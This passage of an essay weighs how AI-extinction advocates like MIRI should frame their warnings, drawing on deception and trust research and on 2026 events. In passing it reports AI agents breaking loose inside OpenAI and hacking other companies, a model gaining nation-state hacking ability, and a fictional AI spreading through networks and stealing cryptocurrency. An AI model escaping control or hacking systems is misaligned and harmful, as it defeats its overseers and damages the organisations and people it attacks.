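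Torres also suspected that Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six because the figure was alarming enough to attract money but not so high as to seem hopeless. This is only a guess, and the same explanation would fit almost any estimate between a few per cent and 50 per cent.

In a footnote to its pilot studies, Rethink Priorities said that advocates shouldn't disguise their true beliefs and mould their message to whatever people like. It said testing could instead help them convey their core principles clearly, without putting people off needlessly. For example, its respondents were more positive about "existential risk reduction" when the term was explained.

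The reply is correct but incomplete, because advocates can use the same survey in different ways. If it shows that people dislike the word "extinction", one advocate will look for a better way to explain the danger and another will stop mentioning it. To tell which an organisation has done, people have to compare the finished message with what its writers believe, since the organisation could have run the same test in either case.

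### What happens when an audience finds out

Soares and MIRI both argue that people can tell when someone is playing games with them. Research on lying gives this little support as a general rule. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Most of the participants were judging strangers, though, with no way to check what they said. An advocate's audience can look at her articles, interviews and funders instead of relying on her manner. Torres, for example, built much of the case against longtermism from posts on a public forum.

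Research on what happens when people discover they were misled is more favourable to candour. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues studied paltering, which means misleading others by saying only true things. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better deals than honest ones, but they risked reaching no deal and damaging their reputations. They defended themselves by saying they had told the truth, but the people they misled cared about the false impression and thought paltering was especially unethical in answer to a direct question. This supports the earlier suggestion to check whether an advocate would give her main reason if asked.

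Trust can also be slow to return. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a game in which they could entrust money to a partner over several rounds. Trust recovered when a partner behaved badly and then behaved well for long enough, but if the partner had also deceived them, it never fully recovered, even after an apology.

Both studies were about money, and the deceivers acted out of self-interest. People might be more forgiving of a campaigner who hid her fear of extinction because she wanted to save their lives, or less forgiving because they felt she had treated them like children. Either way, the harm depends on how likely people are to find out, and a movement that debates its marketing in public should expect them to.

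### Did 2026 prove the blunt speakers right?

By September 2026, people inside AI companies were saying in public what MIRI had been saying for years. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, who wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how one such warning went viral in the same week that Amodei, Altman and Musk talked about slowing development. Soares (2026) then made his case in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* on the news site Zeteo, which had arranged for a sceptic to reply the next day.

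The people who had refused to soften their message may deserve credit, but AI had changed at the same time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list what had happened since the book came out: an Anthropic model had acquired the hacking ability of a nation state by March, agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. The public heard louder warnings and saw better evidence for them in the same few months, so the effect of the warnings is as hard to isolate as the effect of an organisation's new name.

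MIRI (2024) wrote in its January strategy update that developments such as the release of ChatGPT seemed to have widened the range of views that people, including policymakers, would take seriously. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the later shift in Washington was almost entirely due to AI getting better.

Warnings of extinction may also have spread because they suited AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that these companies defend themselves in a new way, by flooding debate with potential future risks. Cigarette companies facing the risk of regulation sowed doubt by calling for more research. The AI companies' interests don't explain MIRI's warnings, but they might help to explain why executives' warnings get so much coverage.

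Some observers doubted that the warnings had reached the public at all. During the September panic, the commentator Andrew Doyle was most surprised by how few people had already known about the danger, although experts had been warning of it for years. In November, Wennerberg described an audience laughing when he asked why opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction had so little to do with each other. But that audience had come to hear a sceptic talk about his book, and it can't have been typical of a country where most people polled by Quinnipiac shared the fear.

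Events in 2026 also showed that blunt speech can sound worse from some people than from others. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, replied that Christiano's position at a leading AI company undermined the warning. Newport's title presents similar statements from Anthropic's staff as a threat. MIRI doesn't build advanced AI, so it can say the same things without inviting that objection.

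MIRI hasn't yet achieved the worldwide halt it wanted, and companies are still developing more powerful systems. But its strategy had one advantage that didn't depend on persuading people at the time. MIRI accepted that officials might ignore it for a while, and expected to keep its reputation for straight talk. When AI agents began to misbehave, Yudkowsky and Soares could point to their book, which had described something similar. Linß was unsettled by how much the book's fictional AI, which spreads through company networks and steals cryptocurrency, resembled reality. An advocate who had talked only about jobs would have had no such record.

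The same record could count against them. If a company builds superintelligence and most people survive, the book's title will be wrong, whereas no single outcome could refute an estimate that put the risk at 25 per cent.
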